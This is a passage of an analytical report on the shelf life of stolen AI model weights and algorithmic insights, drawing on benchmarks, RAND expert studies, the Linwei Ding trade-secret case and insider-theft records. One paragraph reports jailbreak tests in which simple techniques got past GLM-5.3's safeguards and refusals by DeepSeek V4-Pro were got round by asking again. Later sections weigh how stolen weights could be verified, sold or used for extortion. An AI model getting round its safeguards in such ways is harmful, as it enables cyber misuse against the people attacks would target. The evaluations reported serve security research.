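The main objection to using the gap as a measure of shelf life is that how long a stolen model stays useful depends on the thief's purpose. A company that steals weights to compete needs a better model than its rivals can get, but an attacker who wants to break into a hospital's computers only needs one that is good enough for the job. The release of a better model elsewhere doesn't make the stolen one worse.

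If a stolen model could write a working attack on a popular browser, it would stop being useful for that once the browser's maker fixed the flaws it could find. If an equally capable model became free instead, the attack would still work, but the theft would no longer add to the danger because the attacker could use the free model. The overall danger would be greater, since many more people could carry out the attack.

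For a criminal, a newer closed model is a poor substitute for a stolen one, because its developer can refuse requests and close accounts. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic and were testing a competitor's product, but AISI, which has no product to sell, also met little resistance when it tested DeepSeek V4-Pro. The model refused a few tasks, and the testers got round this by asking again. A criminal's realistic alternative to theft is therefore the best open-weight model, and the cybersecurity gap of four to seven months is a fair estimate of how long a stolen model would let criminals do more than they otherwise could.

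AISI regards that gap as time for defenders to prepare. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete exploits by itself, to selected defenders but not to the public. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months after the announcement, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities. Anyone who had stolen Mythos Preview in April could have attacked flaws that defenders had not yet found. By September some of those flaws would have been fixed, so users of GLM-5.3 could not have exploited them.

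Finding a flaw doesn't protect anybody until the fix reaches users, and the fix can show attackers where to look. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 used fixes in this way to produce attacks on six releases of Firefox. Defenders may still be gaining ground overall. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) takes the rush of critical disclosures in October 2026, and the strain on the people responding to them, as a sign that the system is working. He expects the number of reported vulnerabilities to keep rising for a long time.

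The value of stolen weights for misuse is similar to that of a stolen radar signature, which is useful until the other side changes something. Software makers can change their products much faster than an air force can reshape an aircraft, but they have to get each fix to every user, and a thief can use the model to search for new flaws after the old ones are fixed.

### The months before release

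The gaps above are measured from a model's release, but someone with access to the company's network could take the weights as soon as training ends. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about 7 months (218 days) before releasing it. Weights stolen when training ended would have had a shelf life of about 21 months, counting those 7 months and the 14 months after release that DeepSeek-V2 took to catch up.

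Recent leads are shorter. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Fable 5. Open-weight models took another 48 to 148 days to match Fable 5, which would make the total lead between five and nine months.

Those extra months can decide whether a theft makes a profit. The hypothetical thief in the earlier model spent $20 million and, after a delay of half a month, earned $100 million a year from stolen weights. The estimates here assume that the weights keep their full value until a free model matches them and then become worthless. Stealing Fable 5.1 on its release day would have brought in about $13 million, which is less than the $20 million spent. Stealing Fable 5 at the assumed end of training, which gives the longest of these leads, would have brought in about $68 million.

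Some models are never released, and a model without public scores cannot enter an index. Both Raschka and Epoch warn that developers may hold better models than the ones they sell. Gaps measured from public scores therefore understate how long the most valuable weights stay useful, by an amount that outsiders can't calculate.

### Distillation as a substitute for theft

A company can get some of the benefit of stealing a stronger model's weights without taking them. In distillation, it sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Epoch's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and the Chinese developer MiniMax of doing this with Claude.

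A model's answers are cheap compared with the research behind them. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Willison's comparison implies an output price of $20 per million tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, and at that price 100 billion tokens would cost $2 million. A company that distils a model has to spend more on complementary assets than a thief who has the weights, because it also needs chips for training and staff who can run it. A new training run might take three months, while the thief could start within days using existing software.

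A distilled model is also an imperfect copy. When researchers used DeepSeek-R1's answers to train smaller models, one with 32 billion weights scored 94.3% on a mathematics benchmark, close to R1's 97.3%. On graduate-level science questions, it scored 62.1%, compared with R1's 71.5%. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 83.9% in mathematics but only 33.8% in science. Narrow skills seem to transfer better than broad knowledge, so distillation may make open-weight models look closer to leading models on some benchmarks than they are in ordinary use.

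It is unclear how much distillation contributes to the narrow gap, and the published measurements don't separate its effect from other causes. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, yet open-weight models stayed within months of the best closed ones. Epoch tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the computing power needed severalfold, which would explain only part of that difference. DeepSeek has also devised efficient training methods, and several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first.

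If distillation explains much of the catching up, a developer that sells access to its model shortens the time its weights stay valuable, since any customer could be collecting answers for a rival. Keeping the model private would prevent this, and would make its weights more valuable to a thief. Mythos Preview is only a partial test of this idea. Anthropic restricted access to it, and Z.ai still had a model with similar abilities about five months later, but rivals could also learn from Fable 5, a strong model that Anthropic had been selling since June.

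## Expert judgements on model weights and algorithmic insights

Benchmarks can show how soon a free model overtakes a stolen one, but not how long a stolen technique stays useful, because outsiders cannot test a method that its developer keeps secret. Most of the evidence on secret techniques is therefore expert judgement. The fullest collection of such judgements is the 2026 study of algorithmic insights by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation.

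They sort insights by when developers use them. Some, such as a new model design or a better way of cleaning data, improve training. Others improve a model after its main training, for example by teaching it to follow instructions. A third group makes a finished model cheaper or faster to run, as quantisation did for people who wanted to run LLaMA on a laptop.

### How RAND gathered the judgements

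The framework comes from an earlier study, *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including 18 current or former employees of leading AI companies. The researchers listed ways to steal weights and estimated how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker, ranging from roughly one person with $1,000 and several days to a state operation with 1,000 people and up to $1 billion. After a first round of estimates, the researchers showed experts tentative scores and invited corrections, which may have kept later answers close to the earlier ones. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks.

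Ten experts met in San Francisco in May 2025 for the study of insights, and ten more took part in their own time. They answered yes or no to whether an attack was feasible and whether a defence would help. The researchers combined the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. They then compared the attackers' scores with the defenders' to find where the proposed security was too weak or too strict. They also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each.

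The five-point scores may look more precise than they are. If ten experts are certain an attack would work and ten are certain it would not, the score could be the same as if all 20 had guessed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix covers a different subject, so it is hard to check how the votes divided.

A different panel of experts might also have produced different scores. Only one of the 20 was an expert in AI research, while four were security engineers, four were security leaders and three specialised in human intelligence (spying through people, for instance by bribery or casual conversation). The participants considered human intelligence the most serious threat. Some cybersecurity experts thought soundproof rooms and similar physical defences were unnecessary or too expensive, while most participants from the intelligence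 services considered them essential against states.

Such experts may know of thefts that never reached a court, so their opinions can fill some gaps in the public record. But they rated attacks and defences, and nobody asked them to estimate what an insight was worth or how many months it would save a thief. The study's claims about value and shelf life are mostly the researchers' own reasoning, informed by the workshop and published work.

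### Six properties of an insight

According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, four properties affect how hard an insight is to protect, and two more affect its value to a thief.

- *Size* is how much information the insight contains. Someone can explain a new prompt format in a few sentences, but a complete training system may run to tens of thousands of lines of code.
- *Access* is how many people need the insight for their work.
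- *Medium* is where the insight exists, for example in code, documents, slides or somebody's memory.
- *Observability* is how much outsiders can work out from the finished product. Rivals could easily see that a model reasoned before answering, but a subtle training trick may leave no visible sign.
- *Transferability* is how easily the insight carries over to other models, chips and tasks.
- *Shelf life* is how long the insight gives its holder an advantage.

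Transferability differs from portability. A method that improves every large model is highly transferable, but it is not very portable if a thief needs 10,000 chips to use it.

An insight's shelf life can end in two ways: a better technique can supersede it, or someone else can discover it independently. Suppose that each has a constant chance of happening in any month, with a median wait of three years for a better technique and 18 months for an independent discovery. If the two are unrelated, the median wait for whichever comes first is

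1 ÷ (1/3 + 1/1.5) = 1 year,

which is shorter than either wait alone.

A superseded technique is of little use even if nobody else knows it, whereas a rediscovered one works as well as before but no longer gives its holder an exclusive advantage. If the second discoverer also keeps it secret, the thief still shares an advantage over those using freely available techniques. Nobody has measured how long a sample of insights took to be superseded or rediscovered. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say only that some advantages last weeks and others may last years.

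They do cite a measurement that helps estimate the head start a stolen insight gives. Between 2012 and 2023, about every eight months, better algorithms halved the computing that language models needed to reach a given level of performance. An insight that halves the computing is therefore worth roughly eight months of average progress, and one that cuts it to a quarter is worth roughly 16. The conversion is rough because a thief may already have a different technique that saves much of the same computing.

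### A model to run or a method to reuse

RAND argued in 2024 that a thief with a model's weights needs nothing else except knowledge of its architecture (the structure developers choose before training) and computing power to run the model. An engineer can remember the architecture, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights.

Stolen weights give the thief immediate use of one model, while a stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some insights strategically more valuable than any single set of weights. To benefit from an insight, the thief needs chips, data and engineers, or a buyer who has them.

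The gain therefore depends on how much the thief already spends on training. If an insight halves training costs, a company that spends $300 million on each model saves $150 million per model until its rivals catch up. A group that spends $3 million saves $1.5 million, and a thief who trains no models saves nothing.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use DeepSeek to show how better methods can partly make up for a shortage of chips. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks, though the company reportedly trained them with about a tenth of the computing and budget. DeepSeek put the computing cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million. That figure excludes earlier research and experiments, and outside analysts estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware.

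### What a thief could have done with human feedback

Their main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to make language models more helpful. People compare pairs of a model's answers and choose the better one in each pair. The developer trains a second model on these choices to predict which answers people will prefer, then trains the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly.

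Someone who stole the method before it was published would have had no model to run or sell, but they could have used it to make every language model they trained more useful. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe this as an advantage that would have compounded with each generation of models.

The method's history suggests that the advantage would have taken years to arrive. Researchers published the core techniques in 2017, when no language models of today's size existed. OpenAI described using them to make GPT-3 follow instructions in March 2022, almost five years later. Anyone could have read about the idea in the meantime, so secrecy probably didn't hold most developers back. They may have lacked a strong enough model, the money to collect comparisons, or practical details that the 2017 paper left out. A thief in 2016 would have faced the same obstacles and lost the exclusive advantage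 within a year.

Such a method is easier for a thief to use today, because strong open-weight models are free. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out techniques that developers apply after training or while running a model. These are often cheap enough for a small team, or even one person, to use on a public model. The claim that insights require vast resources therefore applies to a new way of training from scratch, but much less to a better way of adapting an existing model.

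### Valuable ideas can be easy to steal

Most employees who use a model never need to read its whole weight file, so RAND suggests giving them access through interfaces that make copying difficult. Algorithmic insights are harder to confine because researchers have to discuss them. The 2026 study lists 44 attack methods, 38 of them from the earlier work on weights. The six new ones include reading a researcher's screen over their shoulder and drawing out information in conversation.

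Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend, though they relied on a few examples and participants' comments and didn't calculate a correlation. One example is the transformer's attention mechanism, which lets a model weigh how relevant each part of a text is to the others. Today's language models are built on the transformer, but participants said an idea like attention could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

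The examples show that a very valuable insight can be very small, but because they are all famous successes, they don't show how value and size are related across ordinary insights. If a one-page recipe took up 3 kilobytes and saved $150 million on one training run, its value per megabyte would be roughly 250 million times the $195 estimated earlier for weights. But value per megabyte is a poor guide to how hard such a secret is to steal, because the thief may not need to take a file.

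A short description may also leave out the tacit knowledge that makes a method work, so the ideas that leak most easily are not always the easiest for a thief to use.

### The engineer who copied Google's infrastructure documents

The case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019, offers a partial check on these judgements. He uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). He copied material into a notes application on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDFs, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Fox Business' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for Chinese companies* reports a total of roughly 14,000 pages and says 105 documents formed the core of the case.

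The indictment lists seven categories of secrets, none of them model weights. They cover the design of Google's own AI chips, the machines that hold its chips, the software that makes thousands of them work together, and a custom network card. Most concern the hardware and systems behind AI rather than methods for training models, so they only partly fit RAND's definition of an insight. Like an insight, though, they could help someone build many models but would be of little use without other resources.

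By May 2023 Ding had founded a company in China, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which proposed to develop software for managing large groups of AI chips. In a company document, Zhisuan wrote of Google's platform, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". To replicate the platform, Zhisuan would have needed thousands of chips, a data centre, a lot of money and engineers with experience in several fields. At Google, Ding had worked on software for graphics chips. To copy Google's custom chips, the company would also have needed a manufacturer able to make them.

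At Ding's trial, prosecutors said their experts had testified that the documents would let him "skip huge parts of the design process" for a system that took Google more than ten years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). The defence compared the documents to one piece of a complex puzzle and argued that the value came from the billions Google had spent on infrastructure, Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports. These claims could both be true, since the documents could save years of design work for someone who still couldn't afford the infrastructure. Neither side appears to have estimated how many months the documents would save.

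Ding's lawyers also said that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. Prosecutors alleged that he copied more of them when potential investors asked for technical details. In November 2023, 18 months after the first upload, he agreed to give 7% of Zhisuan to an affiliate of MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme, in return for capital. As with JHL Biotech, investment came long before any product. The FBI searched Ding's home in January 2024, so the case doesn't show whether Zhisuan could have built a working system or how long that would have taken.

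On 29 January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. In June Judge Vince Chhabria found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August the judge threw out the espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand.

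The judge's reason was largely timing. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that the evidence suggested Ding wanted to "make money off the Chinese government" by late 2023, months after most of the copying. The judge saw no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were connected with the government or that Ding meant to give it the secrets. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The ruling addressed whom Ding meant to benefit and did not decide how useful the documents were.

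Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October 2026 the US government imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related investment entities, and barred Americans from buying significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The sanctions may make it harder for Zhisuan to raise money, which was one of its greatest needs.

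### Which older secrets the AI secrets resemble

Documents on AI infrastructure are most like weapons designs. A thief still has to build what they describe, with parts from many suppliers and skills that the documents only partly record. But AI hardware goes out of date much faster than a fighter aircraft. If the documents had a half-life of two years and the thief took three years to build from them, 35% of their value would remain, compared with 57% for the hypothetical fighter.

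Model weights are more like a finished product. A country that captured an intact F-22 could fly it without knowing how to build one, but it would have only one aircraft and would soon run out of spare parts. A thief with model weights can copy them perfectly and run as many copies as the available chips allow, but doesn't learn how to produce the next model.

A compact algorithmic insight is more like a trading signal. An employee can take it to a rival from memory, as Jane Street accused its former traders of doing, and it loses value as others discover it. It also resembles GlaxoSmithKline's drug development platforms, because a company that already has the staff and equipment can use it on one product after another.

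## Case records on who steals, when and for whom

If thieves choose secrets they can use, the four kinds of secrets should attract different thieves. The earlier model of delay, shelf life and complementary assets leads to three predictions.

- People who steal fast-decaying secrets should already have a use lined up. Someone who takes a trading signal with a half-life of three months and then spends a year looking for a buyer has 6% of its value left. For a drug process with a half-life of ten years, the same search costs only 7%.
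- Secrets that need factories should go to firms or states that have them.
- Secrets that anyone can use at once should attract the widest range of thieves, including extortionists and people with no buyer in mind.

### The collections of cases

The most detailed records of thefts by employees come from CERT, a cybersecurity programme at Carnegie Mellon University. *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2011) analyses thefts by current or former employees, contractors and business partners. *Spotlight On* (Collins, Spooner and colleagues, 2013) focuses on insiders who stole for foreign companies or governments. Both studies are old, and neither covers AI models.

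Kim's *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (2021) uses court filings to compile what appears to be the newest full set of cases under the main US law on trade secret theft. The think tank CSIS keeps a list of reported Chinese espionage against the United States.

| Collection | Size | Period | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues | 48 insider thefts | Gathered from 2002 to 2011 | Thefts that never led to a US prosecution |
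| Collins and colleagues | 29 insider thefts for foreign beneficiaries | Published in 2013 | Classified and export-controlled material |
| Kim | 190 cases, 276 defendants | 1996–2020 | Cases under other laws, such as wire fraud |
| CSIS | 224 incidents | Since 2000 | Smuggling, more than 1,200 company lawsuits, other countries' spies |

All four leave out thieves who were never caught, and there may be many of them. In January 2022 the FBI's director said the bureau had over 2,000 investigations into Chinese government attempts to steal information and technology, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2025). Kim's figures show only about 16 people a year, of all nationalities, facing charges under the Act from 2017 to 2019. The number of prosecutions also depends on how much effort goes into pursuing them. Dreyfuss and Lobel report 11 in the law's first five years and 124 by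 2012, after the FBI had put more resources into such cases. Priebe (2014), in *The Economic Espionage Act of 1996*, points out that companies often prefer to avoid a criminal trial because it could expose more of the secret.

Thieves who took a secret to a new job or company are probably overrepresented in the records, because their thefts are easier to notice. Some of the companies in the CERT cases discovered a theft when a new competitor suddenly appeared. One thief demonstrated a slightly modified version of his former employer's software at a trade show, where his old colleagues saw it. Someone who trades quietly on a stolen signal, or passes documents to a spy agency, leaves fewer clues.

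Case records are also likely to leave out people who steal with no use in mind, because of how the law defines the crime. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) explains that to be guilty of ordinary trade secret theft, a person must know that the theft will injure the owner to someone else's benefit. According to Bay Area Criminal Defense (2019), a California court acquitted a man named Shiah because he had kept his former employer's files only for reference and never used them at his new company.

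Some defendants in the records may have stolen nothing. Kim found that 18% of the finished cases ended with no conviction or with a conviction only for a lesser offence, such as lying to investigators. The figure was 26% for defendants with Asian names and 11% for those with Western names. Kim treats such outcomes as a sign of false accusations but accepts that charges can fail for other reasons. The study's co-sponsor, the Committee of 100, campaigns for Chinese Americans, but Stanford SCCEI's *Racial Profiling under the Economic Espionage Act* also describes evidence of possible prejudice in these prosecutions. The number of cases involving China therefore partly reflects where investigators look.

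### Thieves with a job waiting

In the 48 CERT cases, 65% of the insiders had accepted another job or started a competing company by the time of the theft, and 56% stole something within a month of leaving.

Moore, McIntire and colleagues (2013), in *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders*, tried to measure the timing more exactly. CERT had 93 cases of intellectual property theft by then, but only 26 were suitable and had exact dates. The researchers fitted a curve to these and estimated that 70% of thieves made their last theft in their final 60 days of employment. The curve also implies that half did so in their final 34 days. However, the curve fits the data poorly, and the sample includes only thieves who left before their employer found out, which excludes employees who stole for years without resigning or were caught in the act.

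These figures fit the prediction about fast-decaying secrets, but they would look much the same if shelf life made no difference. Employees lose access to all their employer's files when they leave, so they have to decide what to copy by then. Moore and Cappelli's team don't give separate timings for different kinds of secret.

Sergey Aleynikov copied Goldman's trading code on his last day there, when he already had a new job arranged. JHL Biotech received Genentech's documents over several years. US prosecutors charged Dongfan Chung, a former Boeing engineer, in 2008. According to CSIS, he had been acting on Chinese orders since at least 1979. He stole secrets about the Space Shuttle, a transport aircraft and a rocket. Old aircraft documents remain useful, so a spy can spend decades collecting them, but a collection of old trading signals would be mostly worthless.

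The cases suggest that a secret's shelf life affects how long people spend stealing it more than whether they have a use lined up. Yu Xue and Linwei Ding had companies ready for material that would take years to exploit, while Yihao Pu took files that lose their value quickly and had only his own trading account.

### Who has the factory

Many of the recipients in the CSIS list were already making similar products. Secrets from General Motors were meant for Chery Automobile, and those from Ford for Beijing Automotive. A group stole seed technology from DuPont, Monsanto and another company for Beijing Dabeinong, a competitor. This pattern is consistent with thieves of manufacturing secrets looking for recipients that have factories.

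More than 70% of the insiders who stole for foreign beneficiaries were scientists or engineers, compared with 21% of those who stole for domestic ones. A company on another continent is more likely to want a formula or a design than a client list, which a salesman can take to a local rival.

Some thieves had no factory and hoped a government would help. Fei Ye and Ming Zhong stole from two American technology firms to make microprocessors at their own company, which would share its profits with the city of Hangzhou. China has also recruited foreign-based specialists through schemes such as the Thousand Talents Program. In *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, a report for the think tank ITIF, Tromblay (2025) considers insiders the most damaging route for Chinese espionage. He repeats a 2019 newspaper figure of 600 recruits at US companies, though most of them may never have stolen anything.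 He adds that China hid the programme after American scrutiny but did not end it.

For weapons designs, the prediction is almost bound to hold, because hardly anyone but a state can use them. CSIS found that 29% of the incidents whose purpose it could identify were aimed at military technology and 54% at commercial technology. Chinese military or government employees took part directly in 49%, private Chinese citizens accounted for 41%, and the remaining 10% involved non-Chinese people, usually Americans whom Chinese officials had recruited.

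The state plays a bigger role in a larger collection of cases compiled by Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US intelligence analyst. He has documented 855 Chinese espionage cases, according to Probe International's *Inside the PRC Intelligence Machine Working on U.S. Soil* (2025), and attributes half to China's Ministry of State Security and almost 30% to its army. The difference may arise because he classifies thefts by the organisation behind them, while CSIS classifies them by who carried them out. Eftimiades (2020) described the methods in an earlier set of 595 cases as sometimes artless, but any service would look careless if judged only by its discovered operations. Breaking Defense asked whether those 595 cases were 90% of the total or 10%.

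American prosecutions are less useful for testing the prediction, because Kim records the beneficiary's country but not whether the beneficiary had a factory. China was the alleged destination for 46% of defendants and the United States for 42%. In an earlier sample, ending in 2015, *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”* (Kim 2018) found that 34% of cases involved a Chinese beneficiary and 48% an American one. A large share of the thefts in these records therefore benefit a domestic rival or the thief's own firm, even though the records probably overstate China's part.

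The charge is a poor guide to who would have received a secret. Only 31 of the 276 defendants in Kim's data were charged with economic espionage, which requires a link to a foreign government. The law firm Orrick (2023) describes two cases in which engineers allegedly stole source code for Chinese competitors but prosecutors charged them with ordinary theft. In *Congress takes aim at familiar foil in US economic espionage prosecutions*, Ritti (2026) reports that prosecutors have struggled for nearly three decades to prove the foreign link and that Congress is considering changes to the law's wording.

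### Secrets that anyone can use

CERT's wider database, which covers fraud, sabotage and espionage as well as intellectual property theft, allows an indirect test of whether ready-to-use information attracts more kinds of thief. Customer lists or data were a target in 29% of all these crimes but only 15% of the intellectual property thefts. Software was a target in 10% of all the crimes and 31% of the intellectual property thefts. Fraudsters can use a customer's details without knowing the business, while source code appeals mainly to people who can build or sell the product. The comparison is somewhat circular, because CERT sorts its cases partly by what the thief was trying to do.

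The three leaks of AI models also involved different kinds of people: outside hackers, apparently someone with approved access, and a customer's employee. None of the leaks is known to have involved a demand for money. But no theft of a leading model has been confirmed, so nobody can say what kinds of people would steal one.

Of the 27 insiders in the CERT cases who acted mainly alone, 37% took information in case they ever needed it, with no specific plan. Moore and Cappelli's team don't say what these insiders took, so it is unclear whether the insiders preferred material that was easy to use. Copying a file takes an employee almost no effort, so even a small chance of needing it later may seem reason enough.

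There are too few well-documented cases to calculate percentages for each kind of secret, but the outcomes differ a good deal.

| Secret | Recipients in known cases | Time from theft to use | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug data | The thieves' own start-ups, a hedge fund, extortionists | 4 days for trial results, 15 for a test procedure; no stolen process led to a drug on sale | Nothing for Xue, $75 million for Cencora's extortionists, about $275 million for the hedge fund |
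| Weapons designs | Foreign states | Mostly unknown, probably years | At least $110,000 for one engineer; nothing for Su Bin, by his own account |
| Trading code | New employers, the thief's own firm or account | Under 3 months to more than 8, by the owners' and prosecutors' accounts | A $40,000 loss for Pu; other gains disputed |
| Model weights | Anyone who downloaded them | A few days at most | None known |

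Noshir Gowadia, the engineer who received $110,000, designed an exhaust nozzle to make a Chinese cruise missile harder to detect. Collins and colleagues describe another engineer who supplied a manufacturer's secrets to a foreign company for more than five years. The company paid him over $150,000, about a third of 1% of the material's estimated value of $45 million or more. Neither man could use the secrets himself, which left both in a weak position to bargain. The largest gains came from trading on information or threatening its owner, which a thief can do without a factory.

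### Why stolen secrets are hard to sell

Clarke suspected that theft depends mainly on how easily the thief can dispose of the goods. If so, secrets should be a poor choice for anyone who wants cash. Moore and Cappelli's team divided their cases into 27 solo thefts and 21 in which a leader recruited or guided insiders. Only about two of the 21 (10%) involved selling the information to a competitor. In *Insider Threat Profiles*, the security company Cyderes summarises CERT's findings that a third of thieves want to start a business, another 40% are joining a competitor, and very few steal to sell the information.

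Stolen secrets are hard to sell partly because buyers cannot judge a secret until they have seen it, and once they have, they no longer need to pay. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem in 1962 for lawful sales of information. Lawful sellers can ask buyers to sign a confidentiality agreement first, but a thief could hardly enforce one.

The thief and the buyer also have reason to fear each other. The buyer may be working with the police or may report the offer to the secrets' owner. In one CERT case, an outsider who falsely claimed to own a competing business persuaded a job-hunting employee to send him large amounts of her employer's confidential material. A company in the United States that knowingly receives and uses stolen secrets faces the same laws as the thief. The foreign company that paid the engineer $150,000 was found out after the engineer's employer interviewed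 one of the foreign company's former workers for a job, and it had to pay a fine of more than $4 million.

A hypothetical offer shows how these risks reduce the price. Suppose that a file would be worth $10 million to a firm if genuine. The firm puts the chance of that at 30%, and sees a 10% chance that the deal will lead to legal costs of $20 million. Its expected gain before paying the thief is

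0.3 × $10 million − 0.1 × $20 million = $1 million.

If the firm could be certain that the file was genuine, the figure would rise to $8 million, but the legal risk would remain.

Hiring the thief avoids much of the problem. An employer can judge a candidate by past results, pay for the secret through a salary, and perhaps deny knowing about any files. The employer also gets someone who understands the material. In another CERT case, the head of a securities firm's public finance department had his staff collect documents for a competitor. He submitted everyone's resignation over a weekend, and they all started at the competitor the following week.

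### Can a buyer test stolen weights?

Model weights are unusually easy to check. A buyer can ask the model difficult questions and score its answers within hours, without the specialists needed to assess a drug process or an aircraft design. The seller of a trading signal can offer a similar test by revealing the signal's forecasts and keeping the rule secret. But if the signal has a half-life of three months, it loses about a fifth of its value during a month of testing.

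A demonstration may not prove that the seller has the model's weights, because the seller could secretly forward the buyer's questions to the developer's paid service and pass on the answers. To rule this out, the buyer would have to see the model run on a computer with no outside connection. An unreleased model is harder to fake, since the seller could not get equally good answers from anything on the market.

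If the buyer tests the weights on its own machine, it already has the file and may refuse to pay. If the seller keeps control of the machine, the buyer has to trust that the file delivered later will be the same. Testing removes much of the doubt about quality but doesn't solve the payment problem. It doesn't reduce the legal risk either, and proof that the weights came from a particular developer makes it harder for the buyer to claim ignorance. A government buyer faces the lowest barrier because it has less to fear from American courts and can offer the seller protection.

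### Extortion

An extortionist doesn't need a buyer who understands the secret, because the owner already knows what it is worth. But the thief may keep a copy after being paid, so the owner is paying only for a promise not to use or share it.

Suppose that publication of a model's weights would cost its developer $100 million, and that paying an extortionist would reduce the chance of publication from 90% to 50%. Paying would then be worth at most $40 million to the developer. If a free model matched the stolen one in quality during the negotiations, paying would be worth almost nothing. The extortionist therefore has to act within months, but the threat is credible because strangers could run the model within days of publication.

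The threat of publication is weaker for a drug process, because few companies could make a biologic from the published documents. The Cencora files were different because they contained patients' personal details, which can harm people even if nobody can make the drug. Publishing a trading firm's signals would destroy much of their value, but the signals lose value every week anyway, so the owner has less to lose as time passes. With weapons designs, the owner is often a government or its contractor, which may refuse to pay and has an intelligence service to look for the thief.

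### Motives that have little to do with use

Many thieves seem to believe the secret already belongs to them. Moore and Cappelli's team found that 37% of the solo thieves had helped develop what they took, and 41% took material despite having signed an agreement about who owned it. Fewer than a quarter tried to deceive their employer. After losing his job, one insider broke into his former office to see whether anyone had made progress on the product he had helped create. Senior staff can share this attitude. In Security Boulevard's *Survey* (2018), three-quarters of chief executives agreed that company data was also "my work, my ideas".

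Such people may be far more common than the court records suggest. BetaNews' *12 percent of employees take IP with them when leaving a job* (2022) reports a finding by the security company DTEX that 12% of employees took sensitive intellectual property when they left. DTEX sells tools to detect this behaviour and drew the figure from its own investigations, so the true rate could be much lower.

A grievance was visible in a third of the solo cases but only a tenth of those with a leader. Usually the employee had been refused a raise, a promotion or some other request. One employee who had been refused a raise took the client database and threatened to put the company out of business. Someone that angry may not care what a secret would sell for, and could do more harm by publishing model weights than by stealing documents few people can use.

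Loyalty to a country is harder to separate from practical advantage. In 22 of the 29 thefts for foreign beneficiaries, the recipient was in the insider's country of birth. Collins and colleagues suggest that a sense of duty to that country may have outweighed loyalty to the employer, but people also tend to have contacts, speak the language and find work more easily where they grew up. In 11 of the 29 cases, the insider approached the foreign organisation hoping for a job or personal gain, and 5 of those 11 chose their country of birth. In the other 18, the foreign organisation took part in the theft or at least knew about it, and 16 of the recipients were in the insider's country of birth. This may be because recruiters look for people with ties to their country, while insiders acting on their own look for the best opportunity in any country.

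## Rules and practices that set how long secrets are protected

Governments and courts have to decide how long to protect secrets, and their rules contain rough estimates of how long those secrets stay useful.

### Classification periods

When US officials classify a document, the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) requires them to set a date or event that will end its secrecy, based on when the information should stop being sensitive. If they cannot, the default is 10 years, or up to 25 if the information requires it. Records of permanent historical value lose their classification automatically at the end of the year in which they turn 25, even if nobody has reviewed them.

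Agency heads can exempt information from the 25-year limit for nine reasons. One is that its release would impair the use of state-of-the-art technology in an American weapon system, and others cover weapons of mass destruction and codes. Exempt records normally lose their protection after 50 years. Records that would identify human sources or reveal key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction can stay secret for 75 years, and for longer only if a review panel agrees. Much of the information about nuclear weapons design falls under a separate law that sets no expiry date.

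The default periods are weak evidence of how long secrets stay useful, because they are round numbers that apply equally to diplomatic cables and radars. Officials also risk more blame for releasing something too early than for waiting too long. The exemptions are more informative because they place weapons technology among the few subjects that the government expects to stay sensitive after 25 years, which fits the long service life of aircraft such as the F-22. If the F-35 test plan of August 2001 had been a classified record under this rule, its protection would end on 31 December 2026, more than 14 years after Su Bin emailed his translation, unless an agency had exempted it.

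### Injunctions and the head start

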